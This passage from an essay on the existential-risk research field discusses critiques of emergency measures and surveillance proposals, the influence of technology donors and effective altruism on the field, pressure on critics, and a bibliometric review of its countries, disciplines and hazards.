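In *Existential security* (2023), Tom Hobson of the Cambridge centre and Olaf Corry of the University of Leeds replied that humanity has no neutral representative. They feared that emergency measures taken in humanity's name would in practice serve a "hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", enforced by the states that are already most powerful. They also distinguished threats, which are direct and close, from risks, which may be only conditions under which harm could one day arise. If governments can use emergency powers against risks,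 the emergency may never end.

Cremer and Kemp's main example is a 2019 paper by Bostrom, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom imagined a technology so destructive and easy to use that it would devastate civilisation unless governments could stop every dangerous individual. One solution he described was to make everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Officials would watch the recordings and could send police or drones. The case was hypothetical, but the paper also included a box of policy implications, which Cremer and Kemp think could be useful to an aspiring dictator.

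Cremer and Kemp give several precedents. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly extended surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fear of a sudden nuclear war led it to give the president alone the power to launch nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died when governments used more emergency provisions, even allowing for the severity of the disaster. This may be partly because badly prepared governments are more likely to resort to emergency powers.

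Cremer and Kemp propose a democratic remedy, in which ordinary citizens would deliberate about which risks are acceptable and researchers would submit their policy recommendations to citizens' assemblies. They argue that diverse groups often solve problems better than groups of similar experts, and that voters would never agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the chance of a distant utopia. They are probably right about the voters, but the United States was a democracy when it passed the Patriot Act and when it gave the president control of nuclear weapons, so elections alone do not provide the protection they want. Future generations, whose interests are central to the longtermist argument, also could not take part in the assemblies.

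Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, defends using the language of emergency about nuclear war. He argues that the threat is objective and that the existing international order has failed to remove it, partly because governments prioritised preserving the nuclear order. This is a fair reply to Hobson and Corry, since doing nothing also serves particular powers, namely the states with nuclear weapons. But anyone who declares an emergency must still settle who may act on it and who can end it.

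How much this matters depends on the policy. A government needs no special powers to store food or move a submarine cable, but enforcing a ban on superintelligence might require inspectors in data centres around the world. Steve Bannon's demands about China at the Future of Life Institute's 2026 assembly showed how easily national interests can enter a campaign meant to benefit all of humanity.

### Donors and critics

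Many of the field's largest donors made their fortunes in technology, and several belong to effective altruism or have close links to it. Besides the gifts to the three main centres, Cremer and Kemp list a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. From the funder's database they also calculated its spending on three subjects up to 1 December 2021:

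- **Potential risks from AI:** $196 million, not all of it for existential risks
- **Biosecurity and pandemics:** $99 million
- **Other work on global catastrophic risks:** $37 million

AI received almost 60 per cent of the total. Cremer and Kemp say that the techno-utopian approach closely resembles the ideology of Silicon Valley, and that some donors also hold advisory positions.

A donor can shape a field by choosing which people and subjects to support, without interfering with any results. This influence is hard to measure because nobody sees the research that went unfunded. The Cambridge centre did varied research with its Templeton grants, which suggests that a donor from outside the technology industry may produce a broader programme. But the Leverhulme Trust, a traditional research charity, gave Cambridge far more for AI alone, so technology fortunes cannot fully explain the field's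 focus on AI.

The evidence of pressure on critics comes mainly from the critics. When the paper came out, Cremer said that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. They had disagreed with colleagues about whether to publish and whether funders might stop supporting them and their institutions. This is good evidence that people were afraid of the funders, but it does not show that any funder retaliated.

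About ten effective altruists helped write a long anonymous critique of the movement in early 2023. Most had insecure, grant-funded jobs or were living on their savings. A reader who thought the movement unusually open to criticism asked for examples, other than Cremer and Kemp, of people who had suffered for criticising it. The critics answered that there would be few examples because fear stops people from publishing. They also pointed to readers who said they had kept quiet because they feared losing funding. A lack of examples can't prove that pressure exists, but it is reasonable to worry about offending a large donor in a field with so few of them.

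*How democratic is effective altruism really* lists several reforms Cremer proposed to effective altruism, including protection for whistle-blowers, money for critical research, more open funding decisions and some control over grants by ordinary members. William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, and other leading members acknowledged the problems, but Cremer said she was "entirely unsuccessful" in getting them to adopt any of her suggestions. In her view, they congratulated themselves on holding an essay competition for critics and left 253 comments on her paper, but changed little.

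In *If EA community building could be net negative what follows*, a forum writer was surprised by how little the movement had discussed her proposals since the collapse of FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The writer thought whistle-blower protection was obviously worthwhile, but that democratic control of funding would be more complicated. Another member argued that democratic funding would be incompatible with finding neglected causes. This is a serious objection, because existential risk would probably have lost a vote on funding in 2005. But the objection does not justify donors refusing protection for whistle-blowers or keeping their reasons for grants secret.

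Some later events count against the idea that donors and colleagues silence critics. Kemp still had a post at the Cambridge centre in 2025. Beard and Hobson, also of the centre, reprinted "Democratising Risk" in an anthology they edited in 2024. Open Philanthropy paid for a 2025 review in which Jehn, Kemp and their co-authors criticise the field for its narrow membership and concentration on AI. People without a secure post may still have good reason to keep quiet.

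### Countries, disciplines and hazards

That review is the best evidence on who does the research. On 3 July 2024, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, and found 3,437 documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". Some were irrelevant because "existential risk" can also mean a danger to a company or a single patient.

The team sorted the documents by linking those that cite the same works. Each shared reference strengthens the link, but it counts for less the more documents cite it. If 100 documents in the collection cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, sharing that reference adds only 1/100 to the link between any two of them. A reference that only two documents cite adds 1/2. Software then grouped closely linked documents into clusters, and the nine researchers removed the clusters they thought irrelevant, which left ten clusters containing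 1,105 documents.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth | About 10 documents in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023 |
| Countries | Authors in the United States and Britain contributed around 60% |
| Gender | About 75% of authors were men, judging by first names; none of the ten most prolific was a woman |
| Main hazards | AI accounted for about a quarter of each year's publications, with climate change close behind |
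| Hazards with little coverage | Nuclear war, asteroids and comets, and the collapse of ecosystems |

The search terms explain part of the last row. Researchers were studying nuclear war and ecosystems long before anyone used the phrase "global catastrophic risk", and most still don't use it. AI's true share may be higher than a quarter, because much of the technical work on AI safety appears on internet forums that OpenAlex does not cover. Diplomats seem to have different priorities. Jehn and colleagues cite an earlier study of the United Nations digital library, in which 69 per cent of mentions of existential hazards were about nuclear war.

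The review's results partly support Cremer and Kemp's claim that analytic moral philosophers dominate the top of the field. By citations and a similar measure, the most influential authors it covers are the philosophers Bostrom and Ord and the astronomer Ćirković. The most productive are Seth Baum, who trained in engineering and geography, and David Denkenberger, who works on feeding people after a catastrophe.

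The field covers many disciplines, including economics, climate modelling, agriculture, psychology and philosophy, but connects them only loosely. All ten clusters share some references with the others, though sometimes very few. In many fields, authors mention existential risk as a point for discussion and then write about something else. No journal covers the whole subject. *Futures* mainly serves researchers who discuss basic concepts, and *AI & Society* mainly serves those who write about AI. Jehn and colleagues conclude that the field is firmly established but still partly isolated from other research.

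Shared references also show only what people have read. A philosopher working alone can cite a climate model, while a team of biologists and engineers may cite papers from just one field. Counting the papers that combine methods from several disciplines to answer one question would be a better test of the founders' idea. Jehn and colleagues think the work on food security comes closest, since it draws on several kinds of expertise to find ways of feeding people after a disaster. But Jehn works for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a leading organisation in that area, and a small group of authors wrote most of the papers. About 85 per cent of the authors in the food-security cluster were men, an even higher share than in the field as a whole.
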